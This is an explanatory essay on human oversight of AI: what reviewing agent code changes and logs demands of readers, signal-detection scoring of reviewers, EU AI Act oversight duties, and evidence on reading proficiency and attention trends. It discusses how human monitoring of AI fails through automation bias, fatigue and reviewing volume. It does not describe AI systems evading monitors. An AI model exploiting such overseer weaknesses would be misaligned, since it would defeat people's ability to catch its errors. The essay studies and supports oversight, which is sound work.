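# Sustained attention and reading capacity in the human oversight of AI

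## What human oversight asks of a reader

Human oversight of AI is the work people do when they monitor an AI system, judge what it produces, and stop or correct it when needed. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines it as a deliberate activity aimed at reducing the risks of using an AI system for a particular task, with success measured by whether harms become rarer and milder. The overseer may be a user, a code reviewer, an evaluator or a clinician. In most of these jobs, much of the work is reading code, records of what a system did, proofs, medical notes or requests for permission. One worry is that this reading has to be long and careful, and that people are losing the capacity for it.

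In a hypothetical example, an engineer at a payments company has one item left to approve before the end of the day. An AI agent, a system that carries out a task over many steps with tools such as a browser or a code editor, has rewritten the part of the program that issues refunds. She has to read the proposed code change, which programmers call a pull request or a diff, and the log of the agent's work. The change runs to 1,400 lines in 23 files. The full log, called a transcript, contains every message, all written reasoning, and every tool call and its result. Her screen shows a trace, which is a shortened or summarised version. All the automated tests pass, but the change contains a silent defect, a fault that gets through the visible checks and that a person finds only by reading, reasoning or writing a targeted test. When the bank's reply comes late, the program sends the refund again,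 so some customers are refunded twice.

She could have stepped in earlier if the agent had asked her permission before changing the refund code, or if she had watched it work and interrupted. Now she has the finished change, and next month an auditor may go through the log to find out where the double refunds came from. *Challenges of Human Oversight*, the report by Langer, Dachselt and colleagues on a 2025 research seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl in Germany, describes much the same range of checks and adds that a person may look at every output or only a sample. Each check requires a different kind of reading. A permission request is a few lines long, but judging it takes some knowledge of everything the agent has done so far. A live feed arrives at the agent's pace, whereas the finished change and the log can be read at the reader's own pace, if she has time. The European Data Protection Supervisor,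 in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), considers checks during operation the most consequential, because the overseer can still act before the output takes effect.

How much an overseer must read depends on the system. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that checking only the output does not reliably catch an agent's errors. It says an overseer must follow, among other things, the agent's reasoning, its plans, the tools it picks, the inputs it gives them and its exchanges with other software components. But many deployed agents run only briefly between checks. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) summarises a survey of 86 deployed agent systems by Pan and colleagues, in which 68% ran at most ten steps before a person intervened and 74% relied mainly on human evaluation. Ten steps can still fill many pages, but the engineer's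 afternoon is at the demanding end of the range, and plenty of oversight happens in shorter pieces.

### The abilities involved

Sustained attention is the ability to stay focused on one task for minutes or hours. *Towards a Process Model of Sustained Attention Tests* describes it as continuous focus with constant mental effort; in one of the oldest tests, people go through rows of letters and cross out every "a" until time runs out. For the engineer, it means reading line 1,100 as carefully as line 40.

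Reading capacity is the ability to read long or difficult text, keep its parts in mind and judge it. A reviewer uses it when she connects a rule about late replies in one file with a refund instruction in another and sees that together they cause a refund to be paid twice, although each looks fine alone. This ability is separate from the habit of reading. A programmer who has not opened a novel in ten years may read code very well, so a fall in leisure reading is at best indirect evidence about code reviewers.

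*An examination of sustained attention during complex multitasking scenarios* describes working memory as the mental store that holds and coordinates the information a task needs. Reading capacity depends partly on this store, which keeps the rule about late replies in her mind while she scrolls through twelve other files.

Mitchell and colleagues define situation awareness as perceiving and comprehending the relevant states of the environment. Suppose an agent asks to delete a table of old records. The request looks the same on the screen whether the agent is working on a test copy, where the deletion is harmless, or switched an hour ago to the live database, where it is disastrous.

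Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough independent checking. The EDPS cites an experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from an AI. Their accuracy fell significantly when the suggestions were wrong, regardless of their experience. An engineer can make the same mistake by approving code because its tests pass and its summary sounds confident. According to research that Mitchell and colleagues review, developers who oversee coding agents treat the agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it will do, and assume that code is correct once it passes its tests. Automation bias can keep even an excellent reader from reading closely, so a missed fault is weak evidence that the reader lacks skill.

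### Hits, misses and false alarms

Signal detection theory is a standard way for psychologists to score this kind of work. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies it to the detection of inaccurate and unfair outputs. Rejecting faulty work is a hit, approving faulty work is a miss, and rejecting sound work is a false alarm. The base rate is the share of items that are faulty.

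Suppose 20 of 1,000 code changes are faulty, a base rate of 2%. Reviewer A rejects 80% of the faulty changes and 10% of the sound ones. Reviewer B rejects 99% of the faulty changes and 58% of the sound ones. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study of language models as overseers, uses Reviewer B's rates to explain the terms.

| The change | The reviewer's decision | Name | Reviewer A | Reviewer B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
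| Faulty | Reject | Hit | 16 | 20 |
| Faulty | Approve | Miss | 4 | 0 |
| Sound | Reject | False alarm | 98 | 568 |
| Sound | Approve | Correct approval | 882 | 412 |

(Counts rounded to whole changes.)

B catches practically everything and looks like the better overseer. The theory gives a different answer, because it separates the ability to tell faulty work from sound work (sensitivity, written d′) from the general readiness to reject (the criterion, c). With H for the hit rate and FA for the false-alarm rate,

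d′ = Φ⁻¹(H) − Φ⁻¹(FA)

c = −½ [Φ⁻¹(H) + Φ⁻¹(FA)]

where Φ⁻¹ turns a rate into a position on the standard bell curve. Both reviewers come out with a d′ of about 2.12. They differ in c, which is 0.22 for A and −1.26 for B; a negative value marks a reviewer who leans towards rejection. B is no better at seeing faults and simply says no more often, at the price of 568 sound changes sent back. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), a paper on testing how well people work with AI, draws the consequence for anyone who designs such a test: scoring hits alone rewards suspicion, so the material should also contain statements that are surprising and true. *Beyond Accuracy* adds a stricter count, the "right-reason hit", for a rejection that names the actual fault. If the engineer sends the refund code back because she dislikes the variable names, she has stopped the double payments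 by luck.

The share of rejections that are correct depends on the base rate of faults as well as the reviewer's skill. Only 16 of A's 114 rejections, about one in seven, concern a real fault. If 200 of the 1,000 changes were faulty, a reviewer with the same skill would be right in two rejections out of three. At a base rate of 2%, someone who approved everything unread would be right 98% of the time. A long run of approvals without trouble is therefore weak evidence that anyone was reading. In live work, nobody can simply count the missed faults, because nobody has noticed them, so researchers plant known faults, called seeded errors, in the material and measure whether the overseer catches them.

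### What the EU AI Act requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of systems that the Act classes as high-risk, including those for certain uses in education, public administration, hiring, credit scoring and medicine. Ordinary software development is not among these uses, so the article applies more directly to a clinician or a benefits officer than to a software engineer.

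In the European Commission's *Article 14* text, providers, the companies that develop such systems, must design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The overseer must be in a position, "as appropriate and proportionate", to do the following:

- understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor it well enough to notice anomalies and malfunctions;
- remain aware of automation bias, which the article mentions by name;
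- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the output, or override or reverse it;
- interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar, so that it halts in a safe state.

Two competent people must separately confirm a remote biometric identification, such as a face matched in a crowd, before anyone acts on it. Exceptions apply in policing, migration, border control and asylum where this requirement is legally considered disproportionate.

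A manufacturer can build a stop button, but the first three items depend on the overseer's thinking, and Article 14 does not say how to measure that. It does not set a reading time, a limit on the length of a log, or a share of faults that a person must catch. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) point out that the Act requires providers to enable awareness of automation bias. A warning on the screen might make overseers aware of the bias without freeing them from it.

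Under the European Commission's *Article 26* text, deployers, the organisations that use a system, must assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority" and give them the necessary support. They must also keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months where those logs are under their control. Competence refers to the person's abilities, so the time that person has for each case, whether an hour or ninety seconds, falls at most under "support".

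None of these duties applies yet. The EU amended the Act in 2026 through the Digital Omnibus on AI, and the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* now gives a start date of 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III and 2 August 2028 for AI inside regulated products. Missing technical standards were one reason for the delay. By October 2026, the standards bodies had published one harmonised standard for high-risk systems, on quality management, and were still working on the rest, according to the updated version of the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) briefing. A milder duty already requires providers and deployers to take measures to support the AI literacy of staff who work with these systems (Data Protection Report, 2026).

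The gap in the standards reflects a lack of knowledge about how to test oversight. Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, compare two methods. An auditor can use a checklist to check whether the overseer has been told about automation bias, has had training and has a stop button. This is cheap, but an organisation can pass even if its overseers catch no bad outputs. Alternatively, researchers can watch overseers at work for a set period and record whether they detect bad outputs, intervene when they should and override correctly. This measures oversight directly, but it takes money and expertise, the result may not carry over to another workplace, and nobody has settled how often to repeat the test after the software or staff changes. Some outputs also have no agreed right answer. Where definitions of fairness conflict,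 the same intervention can be correct under one definition and a false alarm under another. Langer, Lazar and Baum warn that without testable standards, almost any arrangement could count as compliant.

The amount of human review a system needs can be measured. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* reports on two systems whose unaided accuracy differed by 0.3 points. To reach 76% reliability, one needed 39.2% human review and the other 29.6%. A buyer who looked only at accuracy would have missed the extra work for reviewers.

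### The argument and its two rivals

The worry about reading can now be put as an argument with three premises.

1. Oversight of AI needs long, careful reading.
2. The capacity for such reading is falling among the people who oversee.
3. No design can take its place, whether a better display, a computer check or a way of splitting the task.

If all three premises hold, human oversight will weaken unless the capacity recovers. Each premise can fail separately. The first is about tasks, and the ten-step systems above suggest that it does not hold everywhere. The second is about overseers, who are mostly adults with professional training, so a decline in reading capacity among schoolchildren or the general public would support it only with further argument. The third is a very strong claim. A single design that let people catch the same faults with less reading would refute it for that kind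 of task, though it could still hold for others.

Two other diagnoses explain the same failures without the second premise. One holds that people could never attend closely for hours, and that only the volume of material has changed, because agents produce it faster than people can review it. *The Sustained Attention Paradox* treats the vigilance decrement, in which people detect fewer rare signals the longer they keep watch, as one of the most robust findings in attention research. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) points to an irony that fits this view: organisations adopt AI to get past the imperfections of human experts, then appoint those same experts to oversee it.

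The other diagnosis is that using AI causes people's skills to decline. Mitchell and colleagues write that "oversight degrades the overseer", and Gaube and colleagues warn of deskilling, the loss of a skill through leaving it to a machine. This decline could affect people who were excellent readers a year ago and spare those who work without AI.

The three accounts can all be true at once, to different degrees, but they lead to different remedies. If reading capacity has fallen generally, oversight needs better readers, through schooling, selection or practice. If the limit is fixed, training will not do much, and it makes more sense to give each person less to read or add more people. If AI use has reduced reading capacity, overseers need regular work without AI. Any of the three could explain why an engineer approves the double refund at ten to six. To tell them apart, researchers would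 need to compare today's readers with those of twenty years ago on the same text, one reviewer's performance on a short change and a long one, and people before and after they began to work with AI.

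## Whether people read less, and less well

The evidence offered for the second premise of the argument above, that careful reading is in decline, concerns three separate things. Habit is how often and for how long people read by choice. Proficiency is how well they understand and judge a text they are given. Stamina is how well they keep that up when the text is long or hard. The engineer with 1,400 lines to approve needs proficiency and stamina, but the best long-run figures are about habit, and the best tests of proficiency are of fifteen-year-olds.

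### Reading by choice

Interviewers for the American Time Use Survey ask a random sample of people aged 15 and over to list everything they did in a recent 24-hour period. Bone, Bu and colleagues (2025), in *The decline in reading for pleasure over 20 years*, used the answers of 236,270 people from 2003 to 2023. They found that the share who read for pleasure on an average day fell by about 3% a year, from 28% in 2004 to 16% in 2023. Because people describe one recent day and the interview is not about reading, they have less reason to exaggerate how much they read than when a pollster asks how many books they finished last year.

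Average reading time did not fall among people who still read. *The decline in reading for pleasure in the US* (Bone, Bu and colleagues, authors' manuscript) reports that readers averaged 1 hour 23 minutes a day in 2006, the lowest year, and 1 hour 37 minutes in 2023. This is some evidence against a general loss of stamina, but it doesn't rule one out. If people who used to read for ten minutes before bed have stopped, the average among the rest rises without anyone reading longer. Each person described a single day, so the data also can't distinguish people who have given up reading from people who now read two days a week instead of four.

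Two details are relevant to overseers. By 2023, people with a postgraduate education were 2.93 times as likely to have read on a given day as people with at most a high-school education, and that gap had widened over the twenty years. The survey's reading category also leaves out reading for work or school, which is most of what an overseer reads.

Children's habits have moved the same way. *The ‘Reading Crisis’ in Perspective*, a science-communication essay from McGill's Office for Science and Society, collects the figures. The share of American 13-year-olds who say they read for fun almost every day fell from 27% in 2012 to 14% in 2023. In Britain, the National Literacy Trust's annual survey found that one in two children aged 8 to 18 were keen readers in 2005. Today one in three are, and one in four do not enjoy reading at all. Enjoyment is weaker evidence of reading capacity than habit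 is, because a child who dislikes reading may still do it well.

### What fifteen-year-olds can do with a text

The main source on reading proficiency is PISA, the Programme for International Student Assessment, in which the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, tests fifteen-year-olds. About 760,000 students in 91 countries and economies took part in the 2025 round. According to OECD (2026), the average reading score across its member countries fell by 28 points between 2015 and 2025. Half of that fall, 14 points, came after 2022, and Cormann (2026), in *International launch of PISA 2025*, called it the biggest drop between two rounds so far.

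The OECD equates the ten-year fall with about one and a half years of learning. This conversion is rough because it uses an average gain of about 20 points per year of schooling at that age, while the OECD's *Student performance in PISA 2025* puts the yearly gain in reading at 11 points in Serbia and 34 in Scotland. The chapter advises against using one number to convert every difference into school years.

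The proficiency levels are more informative, because they describe tasks. A student at Level 2, which the OECD treats as the basic level, can find the main idea in a text of moderate length. A student at Level 5 can follow a lengthy text, handle abstract or counterintuitive ideas, and use implicit cues to tell fact from opinion. The Level 5 tasks are the ones that resemble an overseer's work. The OECD's *Fifteen-year-old students in Costa Rica and the context in which they learn* gives the averages for all member countries in 2025, when 69% of students reached Level 2 or higher and 6% reached Level 5 or higher. Since 2015, the share below Level 2 has grown by 10 percentage points, and the share at Level 5 or above has shrunk by two points, or roughly a quarter of its 2015 level.

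The averages combine countries where young people's reading scores changed very differently. Between 2022 and 2025, scores fell by 45 points in Latvia and 38 in Israel, did not change in the United Kingdom, and rose by 16 in Türkiye.

The OECD's own accounts of the causes vary in caution. Cormann, its secretary-general, said in his launch speech that more screen time and less reading for pleasure had "gone hand in hand" with weaker results. Schleicher (2026), in *PISA 2025*, says a combination of factors is likely: reading on screens, less reading for enjoyment, and changed attitudes to school since the pandemic. The chapter on student performance, the most cautious of the three, finds no single explanation and says that the trends in online activity do not establish a direct link with reading scores. The results do not correspond to school closures either. Sweden kept its schools open in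 the spring of 2020 and lost 21 points, while Costa Rica closed them for about 20 weeks and saw no significant change. The cause matters for any forecast about overseers, because damage from the pandemic would fade as younger children reach fifteen, whereas a lasting change in how children read would affect every later cohort.

### Long texts and staying power

PISA also provides the best available evidence on reading stamina. In its reading test, students' success rates fell fastest on tasks with longer texts. Between 2018 and 2022, the losses were concentrated in tasks that require students to evaluate a text or combine several pieces of information, and were smallest in tasks that only require them to find one fact. By 2025 the decline had spread more evenly across task types, but text length remained a strong driver. A reviewer who must connect a rule in one file with an instruction in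 another relies on combining information, one of the skills that declined most between 2018 and 2022.

Students also hurried more. The test opens with short, simple statements that measure how quickly and accurately a student reads. According to the chapter, the share of "hasty readers", who answered these quickly but wrongly, rose from almost 7% in 2018 to 11% in 2025, though the OECD's *PISA 2025 Results (Volume I)* puts the 2025 figure at 9%. Quick wrong answers also became more common in the rest of the test, and students reached more of the questions. Scores fell more in the later sections than in the early ones.

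The OECD's *Trends in reading scores over three PISA cycles* tested whether a shorter span of concentration could explain the fall in reading scores, and found no sign that students now tire sooner. Each student takes two subjects, an hour each, in random order. In every round, students who took reading second scored more than 10 points lower than those who took it first. That gap should have grown if students were tiring sooner, but it did not. More often than not, the fall since 2018 was steeper among students who took reading first.

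A second check used the questionnaire, in which some statements describe loneliness at school and others describe making friends there easily. A student who gives the same answer to all of them is not paying attention. The share of students who did this was slightly lower in 2025 than in 2018 or 2022. The analysts conclude that fatigue did not contribute significantly to the trends.

The two sets of findings are compatible if students now handle demanding texts less well from the start of the test, rather than tiring sooner. This seems to be the case, since they were already less accurate on the opening statements, before they could have tired. It is harder to say whether they are less able to read such texts or less willing. PISA has no effect on a student's grades, and in most countries students reported putting less effort into it than in earlier rounds. But lower effort alone does not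 easily explain the decline, because students took the science test in the same sitting and its average score did not change significantly after 2022. A low-stakes test of teenagers may also overstate how much a similar change would affect an overseer, who is paid to read and is accountable for the result.

Evidence about university students is much thinner. The best-known account is a 2024 article in *The Atlantic* by the journalist Rose Horowitch, who spoke to 33 professors about students at elite colleges who struggle to finish a whole book. An essay from the McGill Office for Science and Society notes that Horowitch herself admits no comprehensive data exist. She relied on teachers' accounts, nobody tested the students, and the baseline is the professors' memory of earlier classes. The essay is right that many similar complaints are a reason to investigate, but they are a poor basis for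 estimating the size of any decline. It also cites Marion Thain of King's College London, who wonders whether Dickens is becoming as much of a slog for today's students as the eighteenth-century novel was for students in the 1990s. A student who gives up on *Bleak House* may lack stamina or may simply find the language unfamiliar, and unfamiliar language is not an obstacle for a programmer reading code in a programming language she uses.

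Horowitch largely blames schools for replacing whole books with short extracts. If so, these students never built up the stamina for long texts, and might still gain it through practice. Some PISA data are consistent with this. Planet Word, a museum of language in Washington, reports that students whose schools set texts of 101 pages or more scored 31 points higher in reading than those who read ten pages or fewer, after adjustment for gender and for students' and schools' social background. But teachers may also set long texts because their students can already manage them.

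The comparison of screen and paper has the same weakness. In the 2018 round of PISA, students who more often read books on paper tended to do better than those who mostly read them on digital devices or seldom read books at all. Strong readers may prefer paper, so this does not show that a given student would understand more from a printed page. Researchers have to test that by giving comparable readers the same text in both forms. The result would matter less for oversight than it seems, because reviewers read logs and code changes on screens. If people do read worse on screens, that affects reviewers of every generation and is not evidence of a decline between generations.

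### What happens after fifteen

The OECD also tests adults aged 16 to 65, in the Survey of Adult Skills (PIAAC). In the 2023 round, the average literacy score across OECD countries was 260 points, and Finland came first with 296, according to an OECD text that Societas reproduces. An average for everyone up to 65 is a poor guide to how well a trained reviewer of thirty reads. A more useful OECD comparison uses PISA and PIAAC results for people born between 1992 and 1994, who were fifteen at the time of PISA 2009, between 18 and 25 in the first round of PIAAC, and about thirty in the second. The surveys sampled this generation but did not follow the same individuals, and the analysts had to convert the PISA scores to the adult scale.

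The generation kept improving up to about thirty in many countries, including Canada, Estonia, France, Germany, Japan, the Netherlands, Singapore and the Nordic countries. The gains around thirty were particularly large in England, Ireland and Norway. In Hungary, Korea, Lithuania, New Zealand and Slovakia, people improved in early adulthood, then fell back to about their level at fifteen or below it. Chile, Israel, Italy and Spain showed no significant change overall.

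In Estonia, the strong readers gained the most. In Hungary and Korea, the later decline was among the weakest readers, while the better readers kept reaching high scores. Further study and work can therefore add a good deal to a person's score at fifteen, at least for people who began well. The generation in this comparison was at school before reading scores began to fall, and nobody yet knows whether the students of 2025 will catch up in the same way.

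### The case against alarm

Sceptics point out that earlier alarms about reading were false. The McGill essay quotes a newspaper that announced in 1907 that "nobody reads any more; at any rate, in France", and another that blamed television in 1979. The National Endowment for the Arts, a US federal agency, changed its message within five years, publishing *Reading at Risk* in 2004 and *Reading on the Rise* in 2009. The present alarm may still be right, but this history is a reason to ask for measurements, and surveys of reading habits disagree. In the Endowment's survey, the share of American adults who had read a book for pleasure in the past year fell from 61% in 1992 to 49% in 2022. In surveys by the Pew Research Center, about 75% had read a book in any format, with little change between 2011 and 2021.

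The time-use survey's definition of reading has also changed. Bone and colleagues report that the survey counted reading scripture as reading for personal interest until 2006 and as religious practice from 2007. It added e-readers to its list of examples in 2011 and audiobooks in 2020, and reading on a phone or computer probably never counted. They expect these changes to have had minimal effects, but the usual headline comparison somewhat exaggerates the decline because it starts from 2004, which was the peak year and still included scripture. The share of invited people who took part in the survey also fell from 58% to 36%. The survey's statisticians reweight the answers to compensate, which helps only to the extent that the people who declined resemble those who answered. In Canada, where one national time-use survey also counted online reading, *Sedentary behaviour surveillance in Canada*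 finds that reading fell among older people between 1986 and 2015, with little or no decline among adults under 50.

There was no past golden age of reading, either. The McGill essay points out that illiteracy was rampant not long ago and that the mass printing of books took off only after the Second World War, at about the same time as television. Today, 28% of American adults can understand only short texts and lists, if they can read at all. People also read far more text than their grandparents did, if messages, websites and subtitles count. This last point is weaker than it seems, because reading short messages gives no practice in keeping track of a long document.

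Book sales are even weaker evidence, because many of the books sold may go unread. Print sales rose sharply in the United States during and after the pandemic, and Bone and colleagues expected to see more reading in 2021 than in 2019, but the share of people who read on an average day did not rise.

The most serious objection is that if reading habits affected proficiency as directly as the alarm implies, American scores should have fallen much more than they have. According to the McGill essay, reading scores among American students have been "quite stable" since national testing began in 1969. The essay appeared before PISA 2025, in which the American reading average was 14 points lower than in 2022. Over the whole decade, however, the American average fell only 7 points, compared with 27 across the OECD and 62 in the Netherlands, though the American sample fell short of some PISA standards.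 Over roughly the same years, American adults, and American children even more, were giving up reading for pleasure.

Sceptics of a decline in reading have a good case on reading habits, because the size of the fall depends on the question asked and the starting year. Their case is weaker on the proficiency of teenagers in rich countries since about 2012. The OECD's analysts looked for measurement flaws that could explain the fall in proficiency and found it unlikely that any did.

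### Who the overseers are

None of these groups is made up of overseers. A thirty-year-old engineer in 2026 was about sixteen in 2012, when reading scores in OECD countries were near their highest. A forty-five-year-old manager had finished school before the first PISA test in 2000. The falling scores come from people who, with few exceptions, do not yet review anything. If today's overseers have lost reading capacity, they lost it as adults, and the closest evidence, on people born between 1992 and 1994, shows that in many countries their reading improved up to age thirty. For now, the general figures give the second premise almost no support.

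In ten years that will change. The students of PISA 2025 will be about 26 and starting work, and in twenty years they will be in their mid-thirties and doing much of the checking. Employers will pick from the upper end of that generation, and a modest fall in an average can have a large effect there. Suppose that reading scores follow a bell curve with mean μ and a standard deviation σ of 100 points, roughly the spread that PISA scores have. The share of people above a threshold T is

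1 − Φ((T − μ)/σ)

where Φ gives the share of the bell curve below a point. Now let the mean fall by 28 points and leave the spread alone. Out of every 100,000 people:

| Threshold | Above it before the fall | Above it after the fall | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| The old average | 50,000 | 39,000 | 22% |
| 100 points higher | 15,900 | 10,000 | 37% |
| 200 points higher | 2,280 | 1,130 | 50% |
| 300 points higher | 135 | 52 | 62% |

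The higher the required reading level, the larger the share of qualified people lost when scores fall. Real figures allow a rough check of the model. In 2015, about 21% of students were below Level 2 and about 8% were at Level 5 or above. The model predicts that a 28-point fall in the average score would change these shares to 30% and 4.6%. The OECD found 31% and 6%. The model is close for students below Level 2 but overestimates the loss at Level 5 and above, because weaker readers lost more ground over the decade than stronger ones.

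Between 2022 and 2025, the score needed to be among the top tenth of readers fell by 13 points, almost as much as the average score. Scores fell by 20 points among students from well-off families, who are more likely to end up in professional jobs, and by 4 points among students from poor families.

The effect on oversight depends on how organisations hire. If an employer keeps a fixed standard, new reviewers read as well as earlier ones did, but qualified candidates are scarcer and cost more. If it instead hires the best applicants for a fixed number of posts, it fills them all, but in the model the last person hired scores 28 points lower in reading than her predecessor. The second approach is more tempting because agents are producing more work for people to check.

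Few employers, however, select for reading. They hire programmers for programming and radiologists for radiology, and get good readers only to the extent that reading ability correlates with those skills. In PISA 2025 the correlation between reading and computational problem solving, a test of working with programs and models, was 0.69. If scores follow a bell curve, people 200 points above average in problem solving will on average be 138 points above average in reading. Hardly any of them will read worse than average, but only about one in five will also be 200 points above average in reading. Employers who select for technical skill will therefore hire few poor readers but not many excellent ones, as was already the case in 2012.

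Training will make up some of the difference, as it did for the generation now in its thirties, provided that students still do the reading. Across the OECD, 30% of fifteen-year-olds use an AI chatbot to summarise a text they were supposed to read. Those who use AI for such tasks score around 20 points lower in science than those who do not, though this may be because weaker students are more likely to use it. An employer can test how well its own recruits read, without waiting for the next round of PISA, by giving each candidate a long code change with a few deliberate errors and counting how many they find.

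## Whether attention has weakened

A person can understand a text and still fail to keep their attention on it, so the fall in teenagers' reading scores does not show whether attention itself has weakened. The two main bodies of evidence seem to conflict. Adults do at least as well on a standard test of concentration as they did twenty years ago, but at work people seem to switch away from whatever is on their screen much sooner than they did in 2004.

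### A five-minute test of concentration

The d2 Test of Attention, first published in 1962, is a sheet of paper with 14 lines of 47 characters. Each character is a "d" or a "p" with small dashes above or below it. The person taking the test has 20 seconds per line to cross out every "d" with exactly two dashes, which is too little time for most people to finish the line. The concentration score is the number of correct marks minus the number of wrong ones, so crossing out everything does not help.

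In *Is there a Flynn effect for attention?*, Andrzejewski, Zeilinger and Pietschnig (2023) pooled d2 results from 287 samples, collected between 1990 and 2021 from 21,291 healthy people in 32 countries. Among adults, samples tested later scored higher. The researchers call this gain moderate in the abstract but small in the results section. The year of testing explained about 5% of the differences between the adult samples' average scores.

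Even this gain is uncertain. It disappeared when the researchers used a method that gives less weight to unusual samples. It was also not significant in Germany, Austria and Switzerland, which supplied more than half of the samples with a concentration score, so the overall rise may partly reflect which other countries contributed samples in which years. In one analysis of the German-speaking adults, a second score, which depends more on speed, fell. The data are better evidence against a large decline in adults than for an improvement.

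Children's concentration scores did not change significantly. Children tested in later years made more errors and worked somewhat faster, though the increase in speed narrowly missed statistical significance. Andrzejewski and colleagues interpret this as a more impulsive style and suggest that children may now equate speed with ability, or see little reason to try hard on a test without consequences. The pattern resembles the growing share of hasty readers in PISA. It is uncertain, however, because the error trend is based on only about 33 samples and, according to Scientific American's *People Pay Attention Better Today Than 30 Years Ago*, children in the German-speaking countries made fewer mistakes over time.

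The greater limitation for oversight is that the test lasts only 4 minutes and 40 seconds (14 lines at 20 seconds each). The engineer with 1,400 lines of refund code has to concentrate into a second hour, and people could have become better at concentrating for five minutes but worse at concentrating for that long. The closest evidence on longer periods is the OECD's finding that PISA students show no sign of tiring sooner than before, but it covers only teenagers and a few years.

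### Time on one screen

The evidence for shorter attention at work comes mostly from Gloria Mark, a professor of informatics at the University of California, Irvine. González and Mark's *Constant, Constant, Multi-tasking Craziness* (2004) reports the first measurements, which covered 14 analysts, software developers and managers at one company that provided computing and accounting services to an investment fund. A researcher followed each of them for about 26 hours and wrote down, to the second, when they opened a program, picked up the phone or turned to a colleague.

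On average, the workers spent 2 minutes and 11 seconds with a device or paper document before they moved on or someone interrupted them. The average on a computer was just under three minutes, which Mark later gave as two and a half minutes on a screen. In UC Irvine's *Your attention span is shrinking, studies say. Here's how to stay focused* (2023), she says that later studies found 75 seconds, and then 47.

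The later studies used different methods and participants. *Neurotics Can't Focus* (Mark, Iqbal and colleagues, 2016) tracked the online activity of 40 office workers over two working weeks and found that the median time on a screen was 40 seconds. When most stays are short and a few are long, the median is usually well below the average, so this figure is not directly comparable with the 2004 average. A record of screen activity may also include brief glances at another window that an observer with a notebook would miss. The drop from two and a half minutes to 47 seconds is so large that some of it is probably real, but nobody has measured the same kind of workplace in the same way at both dates.

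A low average can also include long periods of concentration. Suppose a reviewer looks at nine windows for 20 seconds each and then reads a tenth for five minutes. Her average is 48 seconds, although she spent more than 60% of her time reading the tenth window without a break. Some of the short looks may be part of careful work. To find the double refund, the engineer has to move back and forth between two files and the bank's documentation, and every move counts as a switch. González and Mark did not consider this kind of switching a problem in itself. They were more concerned about switches between projects, which happened about every 12 minutes.

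These figures describe behaviour in a particular setting. In the first study's office, phones rang and people called over cubicle walls, and a period of work ended whether the worker was interrupted or lost interest. The same workers might have read for an hour in a library. Mark also attributes the trend to people's surroundings. In Columbia Magazine's *Can't Concentrate?*, she says that people spend more and more time with technology, which makes it difficult to focus.

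### The eight-second attention span

The best-known figure in this debate, an attention span of eight seconds, has no research behind it. McSpadden (2015) reported in *Time* magazine that people now lose concentration after eight seconds, one second sooner than a goldfish, and cited a Microsoft study. That study, Microsoft Canada's *Attention spans* (2015), is a report written for advertisers. It shows a fall from 12 seconds in 2000 to eight in 2013, but takes those numbers from a website called Statistic Brain.

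Microsoft researchers gave 2,000 Canadians a survey with attention games and recorded the brain activity of 112 people. As PolicyViz's *The Attention Span Statistic Fallacy* points out, they did not test how long anyone's attention lasted. Their results give little support to the idea that younger people are more distracted. In the games, 31% of people aged 18 to 34 showed high sustained attention, compared with 35% of those aged 55 and over, and the researchers concluded that sustained attention is not significantly related to age.

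An article by Ceros traced the claim further back. The oldest saved copy of the Statistic Brain page, from February 2012, credits only the Associated Press, without an author, title or date. The page later cited a study of web browsing, but that study contains nothing about past attention spans or goldfish. American University's *The Myth of the Shrinking Attention Span* (2025) also looked for studies behind the claim and found none. In the press article *Is Your Attention Span Shorter Than a Goldfish's?*, the psychologist Michael Posner says there is no real evidence that healthy adults' attention has changed since the late 1800s.

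Researchers rarely measure an attention span directly. Simon, Gallen and colleagues did so in *Quantifying attention span across the lifespan* (2023), using a test in which a square flashed on a screen every second and a half. Participants had to press a key only when the square appeared in the upper half. Their attention span was their longest run without an error or an unusually slow response. It averaged 76 seconds in young adults, 67 in older adults and 30 in children. People may be able to concentrate for longer than these figures suggest, because one slow key press ended a run and the next could begin at once. A break halfway through the test also limited spans to little more than three minutes. Since there are no earlier results from this test, it cannot yet show a trend.

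### Short videos and smartphones

Short videos on apps such as TikTok are the most commonly suspected cause of any decline in attention. *Feeds, feelings, and focus* (2025), a meta-analysis of 71 studies with 98,299 participants, found that people who used them more tended to have poorer attention (r = −0.38) and poorer inhibitory control, the ability to hold back an impulse (r = −0.41). A correlation of 0 means no relationship and −1 a perfect inverse one. If video use and attention both follow a bell curve, r = −0.38 means that about 38% of the heavier-using half still have above-average attention, compared with 62% of the lighter-using half.

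The evidence is narrower than the number of participants suggests. Brown (2025), in *Study*, a sceptical article in *Reason* magazine, notes that the results on cognition come from only 14 of the 71 studies, all of them from China. The correlation with cognition as a whole was −0.20 for time spent watching, −0.37 for addictive use and −0.55 for emotional attachment to the apps. Brown argues that if watching did the damage, the correlation with viewing time should be stronger. This is somewhat persuasive, but the correlation could also be weak because people estimate their own viewing time badly. The correlation for addictive use is stronger partly because researchers define addiction as use that a person cannot control, so people who score high on it are likely to have poor self-control.

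*Short video addiction and its impact on cognitive functioning* (Mona, Roshith and colleagues, 2026), a review of 23 studies of people aged 11 to 31, has the same limits. The reported correlations between addiction and attention ranged from about −0.2 to −0.6, but 21 of the studies were correlational surveys taken at a single point in time. Twenty came from China, and only three reported confounding variables, such as stress, that might affect both viewing and attention.

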